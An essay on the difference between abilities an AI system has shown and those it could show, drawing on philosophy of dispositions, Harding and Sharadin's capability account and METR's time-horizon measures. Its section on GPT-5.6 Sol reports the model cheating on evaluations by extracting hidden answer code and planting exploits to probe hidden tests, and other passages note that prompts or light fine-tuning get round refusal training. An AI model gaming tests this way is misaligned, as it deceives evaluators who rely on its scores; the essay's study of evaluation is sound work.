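# Observed and observable abilities: what an AI system has shown and what it could show

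## What separates an observed ability from an observable one

An observed ability of an AI system is one that the system has shown, in ordinary use or in a test. An observable ability is one that the system would show under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone has set them up. For most machines the difference hardly matters, since anyone who has watched a dishwasher for a week has seen what it can do. It matters for general-purpose AI because a company can give one small job to a system with a wide range of abilities.

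Suppose a railway company uses a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) only to answer questions about its timetable. Another company gives the same job to a lookup program, which picks the stations and the time out of each question and prints the matching row of a table. Over 10,000 questions, both systems give identical, correct answers, so their observed abilities are the same. But the language model could also translate a letter, write a short computer program or summarise a contract if asked, and the lookup program could do none of this, however the request was worded.

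The set-up is ordinary. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international survey of the research on advanced AI, uses much the same case to illustrate how AI reaches the public, with one company designing a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's general-purpose system (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### Models, products and tests

The phrase "if someone asked it to" leaves out some technical details. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted, mostly using text. Its input is called a prompt, which can contain a company's standing instructions as well as the passenger's question. Developers can also change the model after its first training by fine-tuning it, which means training it on more data, such as a railway's old correspondence with customers.

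A passenger deals only with a product, which is the model plus the instructions, filters, tools and interface through which people use it. (Bengio and colleagues call the product a "system"; in their example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is the system around it.) The distinction matters when deciding which of the two has an ability. The railway's product may well refuse to translate a letter because the company's instructions limit it to timetables, while the model inside translates letters easily under a different prompt.

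A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring, used to compare systems. A harness, often called scaffolding, is the software around a model that feeds it the task, manages its memory and gives it tools such as a calculator. Elicitation means finding conditions under which a system shows an ability it already has, for example by rewording the prompt, allowing more time or using a better harness.

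### Four groups of abilities

*AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks, and treats the tasks as measuring instruments. On that view, one correct answer about the 9.14 to the coast is evidence of an ability, and the ability is whatever in the system accounts for answers like it. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Without that last phrase, "observable ability" would mean almost nothing, because almost any system will do almost anything under generous enough conditions. For example, the lookup program would "translate" a letter if an engineer first typed the translation into its table.

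An ability is observed if the system has shown it in use or in a test. It is observable if the system would show it under specified conditions that people can achieve. It is untested if nobody has run a suitable test, so the system may or may not have it. Every observed ability is also observable, provided that nobody has altered the system since, because conditions that have occurred once can occur again. But an observable ability may not have been observed, and the railway's language model is a clear example.

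We can sort a system's abilities into four groups. The table does this for the two railway systems, based only on the companies' own logs and what people know about how each system works.

| | Language model | Lookup program |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Answering timetable questions | Answering timetable questions |
| Present but not shown | Translating a letter, writing a short program, summarising a contract | Finding trains that are in the table but that no passenger has asked about |
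| Absent | Recognising a station in a photograph, if the model accepts only text | Translating, writing code, summarising |
| Unknown | Redesigning the whole timetable after a bridge closes | Hardly anything |

The second row can usually be filled in because somebody has seen the ability somewhere else. The model's developer has very probably tested it on translation. If so, translation is an observed ability in the developer's records but not in the railway's. Anyone claiming that a system "has shown" an ability therefore needs to specify whose records they mean.

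Only the "unknown" row describes the state of the evidence. The language model either can or cannot redesign the timetable, but people don't know which. A clear success in a test would move the ability to the "shown" row. A failure would be weaker evidence that the ability is absent, since the test may have been a bad one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives the usual caution that a claim of inability "is only as good as the effort spent asking". The lookup program can be placed in the "absent" row without relying on a failed test, because anyone can read its code and table from end to end and find nothing in them that translates. Nobody can yet read the weights of a large neural network in that way.

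### Narrow use and narrow systems

Both railway systems do a narrow job, but only the lookup program is narrow AI. Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as a model or system *designed* to perform only one specific task or a few very similar ones. The language model is a general system that the railway company has limited to a narrow job. If the company withdrew its standing instructions, the model's observed abilities might multiply within a day without any change to the model.

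European law also classifies a model by what it can do, whether or not it has done it yet. The EU's AI Act, as the European Commission quotes it, counts a model as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can do many different tasks well, however the company brings it to market. A firm could not make a general model narrow by selling it as a timetable assistant. The rest of the wording concerns what the model is capable of, although the verb "displays" might suggest that it must already have shown its range. The Commission's guidelines use indicative criteria, including the amount of computation, to identify general-purpose models, but the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* points out that a model can meet them and still fall outside the definition if the tasks it can competently perform are too narrow. Under the guidelines, this would exclude a model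 that only transcribes speech, for example.

Some systems reveal their range even in narrow use, and a chess program is the standard example. It accepts a position on the board and returns a move. After 10,000 games against strong opponents, observers have seen nearly everything it can do. What they haven't seen, such as how it would play with ten times as long to think, is a further degree of the same ability. The program also finds good moves in positions that no one has reached before, so a system can be very flexible within its field and still have almost nothing in the "present but not shown" row.

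It is reasonable to judge a specialised system by its results when its surroundings are constrained enough. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, accepts that an evaluator in such a case need not appeal to more general abilities. It warns against making this the default, because evaluators would then collect isolated successes and miss the competences that let a system cope with variation and change.

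If a language model had played the same 10,000 games, move for move, the record would be identical, but it would no longer fairly represent the range of what the system can do. We could infer the chess program's range from its record because we knew how people had built it, what it accepts and what it can return. A long record in one job supports the conclusion that a system can do little else only when we have that kind of knowledge about the system.

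### Capability and propensity

Researchers who test AI also distinguish capability from propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Capability and propensity do not correspond to observable and observed ability. The reason is clearest in the mathematics of capability and propensity in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026).

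For capabilities they use a standard formula from the theory of human testing. If a system has capability θ and a task has difficulty b, the chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a is a positive number that fixes how sharply success gives way to failure around the point θ = b. At that point the chance is exactly one half. More capability always raises the chance and never lowers it. Propensities behave differently, since a system can have too much of one as well as too little. One of their test questions offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the $10, a reckless one goes for the $500, and only a system with a moderate attitude to risk picks the $30. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a lower and an upper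 limit and multiply two curves of the kind above, one rising and one falling. After some rescaling, the chance of success is 1 in the middle of the band and about one half at either limit.

A propensity can hide a capability. For example, a system may be able to assign staff to tasks in the most productive way but have a bias about age or gender, and so assign them poorly when it has that information. Something similar could happen on the railway. When asked for the cheapest route, the language model might tend to give the fastest one, even though it easily finds the cheapest when the prompt includes a firmer instruction to do so. The log would then contain failures at something the model can do.

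But propensities can also be observed or merely observable. How the language model tends to respond when a passenger demands another passenger's travel plans is a propensity, but if no passenger has ever tried it, the log has no record of the response. Prompts can also shift these tendencies. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* uses system prompts (standing instructions) to push a model along a scale from −3 to +3. Whether a fact about a model has been observed is a separate question from whether it concerns a capability or a propensity.

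The capability formula also explains why 10,000 perfect answers can reveal so little. If a is 1 and timetable questions have a difficulty of 0, a system with a capability of 10 would average less than half a mistake in 10,000 questions, and a system with a capability of 20 would make practically none. Both logs would most likely be free of mistakes, despite the enormous difference in capability. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes evaluation that records how well a system does on a particular test from evaluation that measures the capability behind the score. For a program that solves mazes, the more informative result is the largest maze it can reliably solve, which can't be found by testing it only on small mazes.

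### Typical and maximum performance

The distinction that work psychologists draw between typical and maximum performance looks closer still. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli introduced it in 1988 with a study of supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance from the cashiers' everyday records and maximum performance from short timed sessions, and found little relation between the two. A session counted as maximum performance only if the workers knew that someone was watching, had been told to do their best, and could keep up the effort because the session was short.

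Sackett later described maximum performance as what a person can produce on demand. In his example, a basketball player who makes seven out of ten free throws when he concentrates has not raised his maximum to ten if he then happens to make ten in a row. Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, so a single lucky answer should not put an ability in the "shown" row either.

Still, typical and maximum performance are both things that somebody has observed, and both concern the same task. A cashier's fastest five minutes at the till are no guide to whether she speaks Portuguese. The railway's language model gets every timetable question right on an ordinary Tuesday and would get every one right in a special examination, so on that task it has no gap at all between typical and maximum. The gap between what it has shown and what it could show is as wide as ever. (The older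 pair of competence and performance, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies to AI, is a nearer relative: it separates an underlying capacity from how that capacity comes out on one occasion.)

### Observability in a functional definition of intelligence

The word "observability" already has a technical use, and *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (Sritriratanarak and Garcia, 2023) devotes a section to it. Sritriratanarak and Garcia want a definition that depends only on a system's inputs and outputs, and they borrow the distinction between black-box and white-box testing from engineering. In black-box testing, testers supply inputs and check outputs without seeing inside the system. In white-box testing, they can see the internals, which helps developers find where a failure arose. Sritriratanarak and Garcia hold that a definition of intelligence should be checkable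 by black-box testing, so that nobody can dismiss a system merely because it does not think as humans do.

They use "observable" to describe parts of a system. The interface is observable, but the internals may not be. They do not distinguish abilities that a system has shown from abilities that it would show. If no passenger has ever asked the system to translate, its ability to do so is unobserved, but black-box testing could reveal it in a minute.

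They come near it in two places. They write that black-box testers should concentrate on inputs that are representative of everything the system could receive. By that standard, the same 10,000 timetable questions are a good test of the lookup program and a very poor one of the language model. Their definition of skill also covers more than any record of what a system has done. They take the set of all possible inputs for a task, rank the possible outputs for each input by how well they serve the goal, and call a system skilful if it picks the highest-ranked outputs often enough across the whole set. In their chess example, the system has to choose well for all "presented" positions. Perhaps they mean any position that someone might present. If they mean the positions that someone has presented, the definition has shifted from what the system would do to what it has done, though for a chess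 program the shift makes almost no difference.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia say that skill alone is not enough for intelligence. If a task has few enough possible inputs, a lookup table can hold the best output for each and score 100% without any other intelligence. In their account, intelligence combines knowledge, reasoning and learning, and their equation for it includes terms for how much a system improves when it receives new data. A system shows this improvement only if somebody supplies the data. They concede that they have not described how to measure the equation's terms, so it remains unclear how much of a system's score would depend on what it has already done and how much on what it would do with data it has not yet received.

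## What it means to have an ability that is not being used

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. Fragility is the disposition to break when struck, and a sugar lump in a dry tin has the disposition to dissolve in water. The railway's language model seems to be in the same position if it could translate a letter but has never been given one. It is hard to say what makes such a claim true when nothing has happened to confirm it. Philosophers have worked on this problem for more than a century, mostly thinking about people, and two of them have recently adapted the results to machine learning.

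Having the ability to do something differs from being disposed to do it. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, note that someone may be able to dance a samba while reciting the alphabet without being disposed to do it, and that many people are disposed to miss their first deadlines, which nobody would call an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reserves the word for agents, so a glass has dispositions but no abilities. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, assume that current language models are not agents but see no obstacle to saying that a model can do something. People readily say that an enzyme can't digest certain proteins, or that warmer air can hold more moisture.

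### General and specific ability

A person has a general ability if they have learned how to do something, and a specific ability if they can do it here and now, with nothing preventing it. Alfred Mele's example is a golfer sitting in his office, who has the general ability to play golf but not the specific ability, because the office has no room for a course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a trained tennis player, who has the specific ability to serve when she is at the service line with a ball and racquet, but only the general ability when she is miles from a court and has neither.

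The railway's model has the general ability to translate letters. While the company's instructions limit it to timetables, it lacks the specific ability to translate a letter for a passenger. ("Specific" here doesn't refer to narrow tasks or narrow AI.) An observed ability must have been a specific ability when the system showed it. An observable ability is closer to a general one, but anyone who claims a system has it must specify the conditions.

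General abilities also differ in how wide a range of circumstances they can be exercised in. Simon Kittle calls an ability global if the range is wide and local if it is small. A tennis player who can serve only on a windless day, on a good court, with nobody talking, has a general ability to serve even when she isn't playing, but it is a very local one. A language model that translates well only when its prompt includes three finished translations also has a very local ability. It is true that the model can translate, but a user would most want to know that it needs those examples.

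### The conditional analysis and its difficulties

The simplest theory of ability, which Vetter and Jaster trace to G. E. Moore in 1912, is the conditional analysis:

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

On this theory, a woman asleep on a sofa can have the ability to swim because she would swim if she tried. The theory is right so often that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, even people who think it false have to explain why it comes so close to being true.

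One problem with the conditional analysis of ability is that it credits people with abilities they lack. Keith Lehrer imagined a person offered a bowl of small red sweets who has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If she chose to take one, she would, since there is nothing wrong with her hands, but she can't bring herself to choose it. The conditional is true, yet in an ordinary sense she is unable to take one. Peter van Inwagen gives a starker case of a woman in a coma. She can't raise her arm, but if she tried to, it would go up, because she could only try if she were no longer in the coma.

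The theory also implies that people lack abilities they have. Someone who can do a handstand doesn't lose the ability by stepping onto a rocking boat, but she would fall over if she tried one there. Similarly, a good golfer sometimes tries to sink an easy putt and misses. A defender can answer that the theory concerns only specific abilities, and that the golfer lacked the specific ability to sink that putt. Vetter and Jaster show that this answer makes it impossible to fail at anything one has the specific ability to do. If you tried to pick up a coin and it slipped, for example, it would follow that you were unable to pick it up.

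Inanimate objects, which never try to do anything, raise the same problem. A crystal glass stuffed with polystyrene packing would survive a blow, but it is still fragile. Philosophers call the packing a mask, a condition that blocks a disposition without removing it. A fink removes the disposition at the moment of testing, like a safety device that turns off a live wire as soon as anyone touches it. A mimic produces the expected result without the disposition. For example, a concrete block wired to an explosive would fly apart if struck, though the concrete isn't fragile. Mimics are as important as masks in AI testing because they can make a system appear to have a property it lacks.

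### The dispositionalists' replies

A packed glass is still fragile, even though it would not break if dropped. Simple "would if" sentences therefore fail for fragility as well as for abilities, so the problem is not specific to abilities. For this reason, Michael Fara, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Smith, the "new dispositionalists", define the ability to do A as the disposition to do A when one tries. They leave it to the theory of dispositions to explain how the packing masks the glass's fragility and how being on a boat masks the ability to do a handstand. Ned Block's proposal to define intelligence by capacities instead of dispositions responds to a similar worry.

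Randolph Clarke objected that this is a theory of something other than ability. If an obstacle would stop me whenever I tried, and neither the obstacle nor its effect is up to me, then it isn't up to me whether I exercise my talent, and in an ordinary sense I can't do the thing. The dispositionalist can reply that Clarke means the specific ability, while the theory describes the general one. I see no reason to resist that reply for software, where questions about both kinds of ability are worth asking and have different answers. For example, a passenger wants to know whether the railway's product will translate her letter, while a regulator may want to know whether the model could do so.

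Lehrer's example of the sweets is a harder case. Fara holds that nothing has a disposition to respond to a trigger that can't occur. He says a rubber ball nailed to the wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped, and the woman in the coma has no disposition to raise her arm when she tries. Clarke answers that salt would then stop being soluble as soon as someone sealed it in an unbreakable container, which is hard to believe. Vihvelin says instead that an ability may be a bundle of dispositions, including dispositions to form intentions in response to one's desires, and that context decides which of them we mean. Vetter and Jaster think the same problem arises for the bundle, because a coma could leave every mechanism in it intact and block only whatever triggers them. They conclude that, in at least one important sense, an agent has an ability only if it can start the action.

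According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Romy Jaster's own theory drops the "would if" sentence and says that a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do the thing. The golfer who misses a putt can still have the ability to make it, since one miss is compatible with a high proportion of successes. But whether someone has an ability now depends mostly on what counts as "high enough" and "relevant", and people testing an AI have to replace those words with specific numbers and conditions.

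### Harding and Sharadin's account of model abilities

Harding and Sharadin work with an imaginary man named Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. To test him we need some vases, which they call queries, and a standard for a correct answer. We also have to settle the lighting, how long he may look, and whether he may pick the vases up. These are the background conditions. For a language model asked to add two numbers, the query is the pair of numbers, and the prompt that wraps them in words is a background condition. (They count everything outside the trained network as background, and call this largely a matter of convention.)

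They begin with a naive test, which runs the model once on one query under one fixed set of background conditions. Under this test, the model has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails. They draw three requirements for a better account from the test's faults.

The test doesn't account for reliability. Kevin might guess right about a single vase. Anthony Kenny gives the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life, and we don't say that he can hit it. Harding and Sharadin's example is UNIFORM, a program that ignores its input and picks every word-piece at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM might give any answer a language model has ever given, yet almost no claims about what it can do are worth making. So more reliable success has to count as stronger evidence. How much reliability is enough depends on the ability, and for a harmful one a single success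 may be cause for concern.

The naive test also fails to separate competence from performance. Kevin can still tell forgeries from originals when the room is too dark for him to do it. A language model's performance depends heavily on its conditions. Including a few solved examples in the prompt, or asking for step-by-step reasoning, can raise its score on a task without any change to the network. An account of ability must allow performance to vary while competence stays the same.

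These two requirements suggest what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, on which a model can do X if there is *some* set of background conditions in which it reliably does X across the queries. They believe most people in machine learning mean this when they talk about capabilities. It is a great improvement, since a bad prompt no longer counts against the model as long as a good one exists.

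But it is also too permissive. Kevin might have memorised all the test vases and their labels. Or he might be sorting the vases by their condition, if the shabby ones happen to be the forgeries. In either case he would score perfectly without being able to detect a forgery. The third requirement is therefore that coincidental success should not count as evidence of the ability.

### Adding 23 and 34

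Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model that is asked for 23 + 34 and correctly returns 57. The model might also return 57 because it was first instructed to output 57 whatever the question, or because it was instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 and happened to produce 57. The output is equally correct in all three cases, but it is evidence of addition only when the model is given the plain question.

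The orthodox analysis can rule out the fixed prompt "output 57", which gives the wrong answer to almost every other sum. But a prompting strategy is any procedure that turns queries into prompts, so an evaluator could choose one that works out each sum first and writes the answer into the prompt. The model would then succeed on every query by repeating the answer it was given. The evaluator would be doing the same thing as the engineer who types the translation into the lookup program's table, and the orthodox analysis can't rule out either case.

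Harding and Sharadin add a condition that plays the role of "trying" in the conditional analysis. On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across the queries: *if* the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X. They call this "trying" for short, but stress that their account does not depend on whether it really is trying. They mean only that, for example, "it was adding" predicts what the model would output in other circumstances better than "it was repeating a number" does.

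An evaluator can therefore test the condition by varying the input and checking that the output changes when, and only when, the variation matters to the task.

| Prompt | Replace 23 with 24 | Reword the question, same sum | Directed at addition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain question | Output becomes 58 | Output stays 57 | Yes |
| Told to output 57 whatever the question | Output stays 57 | Output stays 57 | No |
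| Told to output a random number from 50 to 60 | Output probably changes, whatever the sum | Output probably changes | No |

The table gives expected results, since Harding and Sharadin offer these as toy cases, not as an experiment. An evaluator can check the rival explanation in the same way, by changing the 57 in the instruction to another number and seeing whether the output changes to match. A model can also pass the test while giving wrong answers. If it returned 56 for the original sum and 57 after the change, and gave the same answers when the prompts were reworded, the best explanation might well be that it was adding, but badly. Its wrong answers would then count as failed attempts, which are evidence against the ability in a way that a random number is not.

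### BERT's shortcuts

The classic real case from 2019 concerns BERT, an early Google language model that is very weak by current standards. BERT scored highly on benchmarks of natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues, whose study Harding and Sharadin use as their main example, found that three simple rules about the form of the sentences could largely explain the scores. One rule was to accept any conclusion that shares enough words with the premise. This rule wrongly accepts that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge", because the two sentences contain the same words.

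On ordinary benchmark questions, a few rules of thumb mostly give the same answers as real inference, so the score can't show which one a model is using. McCoy and colleagues wrote new examples on which the two give different answers, and BERT's performance fell. The new examples showed that the benchmark had measured BERT's ability to apply the rules of thumb, which people had mistaken for an ability to infer.

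Memorised answers produce the same effect with much stronger models. Harding and Sharadin also describe a 2023 study of GPT-4's causal reasoning, in which Kıcıman and colleagues found that the model had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs. A high score on those pairs would have been very little evidence that GPT-4 could reason about causes.

### The evaluation protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn their definition into a procedure:

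1. Decide what will count as doing X, and write many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Run every query through the model.
4. Using a test chosen in advance, such as the perturbation test, work out which outputs are directed at X. Throw the others away.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions, it can do X. If there is no such set, it can't.

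In step 4, the evaluator discards refusals, whereas an ordinary benchmark marks them as wrong answers. The reason is that a refusal is no evidence about whether the model would succeed if it attempted the task. Harding and Sharadin add that if the model attempts only a narrow range of the queries, the evaluator should be wary of concluding anything about its ability.

A "no" at step 5, like any failed test, is weaker evidence than a "yes", because an evaluator can try only some of the possible conditions.

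The account also handles masks. Suppose a company puts a filter between the model and the user, and the filter catches every harmful output. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks a "deployment-specific" one. The filter masks the general ability as packing masks the fragility of a glass. A model can also have the deployment-specific ability without the general one, if it has memorised every question it will ever meet in a particular job. Kevin would be in the same position if he worked for an auctioneer who sold only vases he had already seen. His ability may be enough for that job as long as no new vase comes in.

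### Limits that Harding and Sharadin admit

The perturbation test measures only behaviour, so it can't distinguish two abilities that would always produce the same outputs. For example, no rewording could distinguish "really understanding" a sentence from being sensitive to which words occur together if the two never led to different results. The test also can't be applied to some abilities, such as translation. Almost any change to a letter changes its correct translation, so the evaluator has no change to make that should leave the answer the same. This is a problem for the railway example, which concerns the ability to translate. It may also be unclear how much an evaluator must reword a question to rule out a memorised answer.

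Behaviour alone will never fully settle which explanation is best. We can't assume as much about how a neural network works as we can about how a human mind works. Harding and Sharadin therefore expect that evaluators will sometimes have to look inside the model and intervene on its representations.

Lehrer's problem of the person with the sweets also arises, in a new form, for AI models. Developers commonly train a model to decline harmful requests by having people compare its outputs and adjusting the network towards the ones those people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often the model tries, not whether it would succeed if it tried. They point out that a little further training undoes the effect and that suitable prompts get round it. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. Most of us would say that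 the model could no longer produce any. On Harding and Sharadin's account as stated, it may still have the ability, since it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

Harding and Sharadin take a repair from Mandelkern and colleagues (2017), on which a person can do A if some action is practically available to her such that, if she tried *that* action, she would do A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "practically available" already refers to ability, so the repair doesn't explain why the sweet is available to me and not to Lehrer's character. For a text-only model, Harding and Sharadin can do better by measuring availability as the probability the model gives to the outputs that would count as the action. This provides a number, but availability is still a matter of degree and depends on the prompt, so someone has to decide how improbable an output must be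 before it stops being available.

### METR's time horizon and the need for a stated reliability

METR, a research organisation that tests the most advanced AI models, publishes a measure called the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

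METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records their times, or estimates the times where it has no reliable ones. A model with a harness then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a March post on the statistics, METR (2026) uses a curve of the same form as the capability formula in the previous section, with the logarithm of the human time in place of the difficulty and the logarithm of h, the 50% horizon, in place of the capability. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon for any other success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

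Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes in that post. Its 80% horizon, calculated from an adjusted figure that METR gives, was about 1 hour and 10 minutes. The same curve would put its 90% horizon at roughly 18 minutes. So the claim "Claude Opus 4.6 can do software tasks that take an expert half a day" is true if "can" means half the time, but badly wrong if it means four times out of five.

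Whether a new model shows progress can depend on the choice of threshold. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, the highest up to then, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons comes from the fitted curve rather than the AI model. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 50% horizon was still about four times as long as the 80% horizon. METR also warns that the two horizons aren't independent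 measurements, because both come from a curve with only two parameters.

A 50% success rate can also hide differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for many individual tasks the ability was either present or absent, and the 50% describes the set as a whole.

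Harding and Sharadin's definition uses the word "reliably" without giving a number, which is reasonable because the right number depends on what people want the ability for. In a January post on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) says that some tasks, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. It also says that nobody can fit a 99% horizon with the present tasks, because that would take about 300 very varied tasks in each band of length. The tests are therefore least informative about the thresholds that matter most in practice. A claim that a model can do something should still come with a success rate, because without one it is unclear what would show the claim to be false.

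### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a time horizon because the model cheated so often. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness.

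If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard method, the 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. If METR discards those runs, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. (OpenAI had to review and approve the post, though METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

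Harding and Sharadin's account clearly rules out the 270 runs. In the run with the hidden source code, changing the problem would change the hidden answer and so the model's output, which means the run might pass the sensitivity half of the perturbation test. But removing the hidden code while leaving the problem alone would very probably change the output too, and it shouldn't. The best explanation is that the model was copying an answer. These runs are instead good evidence that the model can find holes in test environments.

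Of the other two figures, the 71 hours was reached by the method that fits the account better. Step 4 of the protocol is to discard outputs that were not attempts at the task, and counting them as failures treats a model that didn't try as one that tried and couldn't. But the protocol's warning then applies, because discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. There were few long tasks to begin with. When METR (2026) announced the current version of the suite in January, it counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more out of 228, and had measured human times for only five of the 31. With most of the evidence gone, the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year of continuous work. The account therefore supports discarding the runs and then not stating a horizon.

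Harding and Sharadin's protocol doesn't address a further problem with discarding runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model faces ten tasks, solves four honestly and cheats on six. If it cheated because it couldn't do those six, discarding them gives it a perfect score when its real success rate is 40%. If it could have solved all six but took a shortcut, 40% is far too low. The discarded runs are not a random sample, and the correct figure depends on why the model cheated. These runs also have many steps, so the model may have made an honest attempt, got stuck and only then looked for the hidden code. In that case the run contains a failed attempt, and METR's standard count is right. Someone has to read the record of each run to find out.

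This makes the 11.3-hour estimate easier to defend than the account alone would suggest. If the model had made an honest attempt each time it cheated, it could at worst have failed, so counting every cheating run as a failure gives something close to a lower bound on how often it would succeed within the rules. The 11.3 hours is only approximately a lower bound on the time horizon, because of the oddity in the curve that Opus 4.6 revealed, and the estimate has a wide interval. It is also the most useful of the three numbers for someone who wants to delegate work under similar conditions and would consider a faked result worthless. Based on evidence outside the test, namely other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, METR believes that the model's software and research abilities are not significantly beyond the state of the art.

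Another option, under both the orthodox analysis and Harding and Sharadin's, is to change the background conditions and run the tasks again. A model has an ability if there are *some* conditions under which it attempts the task and reliably succeeds, and METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. With a firmer instruction, or an environment with no hidden code to find, real attempts might replace many of the discarded runs. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so rerunning it would still not test whether GPT-5.6 Sol can reliably do a 71-hour task.

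## Which test conditions count, and where revealing an ability becomes adding one

An evaluator who doubts a test result can rerun the test after rewording the prompt, or after retraining the model for six months. Both change the conditions, but few people would accept the result after retraining as evidence of what the original model could do. A claim about what a model can do therefore depends on which changes the speaker allows.

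Nobody has tested whether the railway's language model can redesign the whole timetable after a bridge closes. The claim that it can do so asserts something different at each of these levels, which run from the smallest intervention to the largest:

1. The product as sold. A manager who types the request into the chatbot gets a workable timetable. This is almost certainly false, because the company's instructions limit the product to the current timetable.
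2. The bare model with the best prompt. Without the company's instructions and filters, some wording of the request usually produces a workable timetable at the first attempt.
3. Many attempts. If the model writes 100 timetables, at least one of them works. The railway gains little from this unless it has some way of picking out the good one, such as a program that looks for two trains on the same stretch of track.
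4. Tools and a harness. The model produces a workable timetable when it can run a scheduling program and keep notes. This is a claim about the model and its equipment together.
5. Light fine-tuning. The model can do the job after training on, say, 200 of the railway's past timetable changes. Strictly speaking, the claim is about a slightly different network, and it implies that the original was already close.
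6. Extensive further training. After months of training on millions of timetables, the resulting network can do the job.

The claim at level 6 gives almost no information about the railway's model. With enough data and time, developers could train almost any large network, even one that starts as random numbers, to redesign timetables, so success would mainly reflect the data and the training method. If level 6 counted, nearly every model would have the same observable abilities.

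The levels rank interventions by how big a change people make, not by how much the change helps the system. A prompt that contains a finished timetable is only at level 2, although it gives away the whole answer. A little fine-tuning is at level 5, even though it may only teach the model to stop refusing.

The gap between the first two levels can be wide. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for its flagship model, reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran that test without the model's production safeguards, and the launched version refuses to write such attacks even as a demonstration. The claim that GPT-6 Astra can write an exploit is therefore true of the model but not of the launched product.

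Researchers often omit the test conditions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models. They argue that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is a claim about only one testing configuration. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often turn this reasoning on or off. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on such models disclosed the setting used.

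### Where the model ends

Once a model has tools and a harness, it is no longer obvious whose ability a test measures. The trained network, which Harding and Sharadin treat as the whole model, takes a list of word-pieces and gives a score to every possible next one. To answer a question, it needs a program called a tokeniser to cut the text into pieces and a sampling procedure to choose each next piece using the scores. Even these parts can affect the results. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 experiment in which a different way of cutting up the text significantly improved language models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles.

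Harding and Sharadin treat whatever evaluators hold fixed across all evaluations of a model as part of the model, and whatever evaluators vary as a background condition. If everyone who tested the railway's model used the same tokeniser, it would make sense to treat the tokeniser as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin add that very complex scaffolding, such as software that chains many calls to a model together, is better regarded as a change to the architecture that creates a new model.

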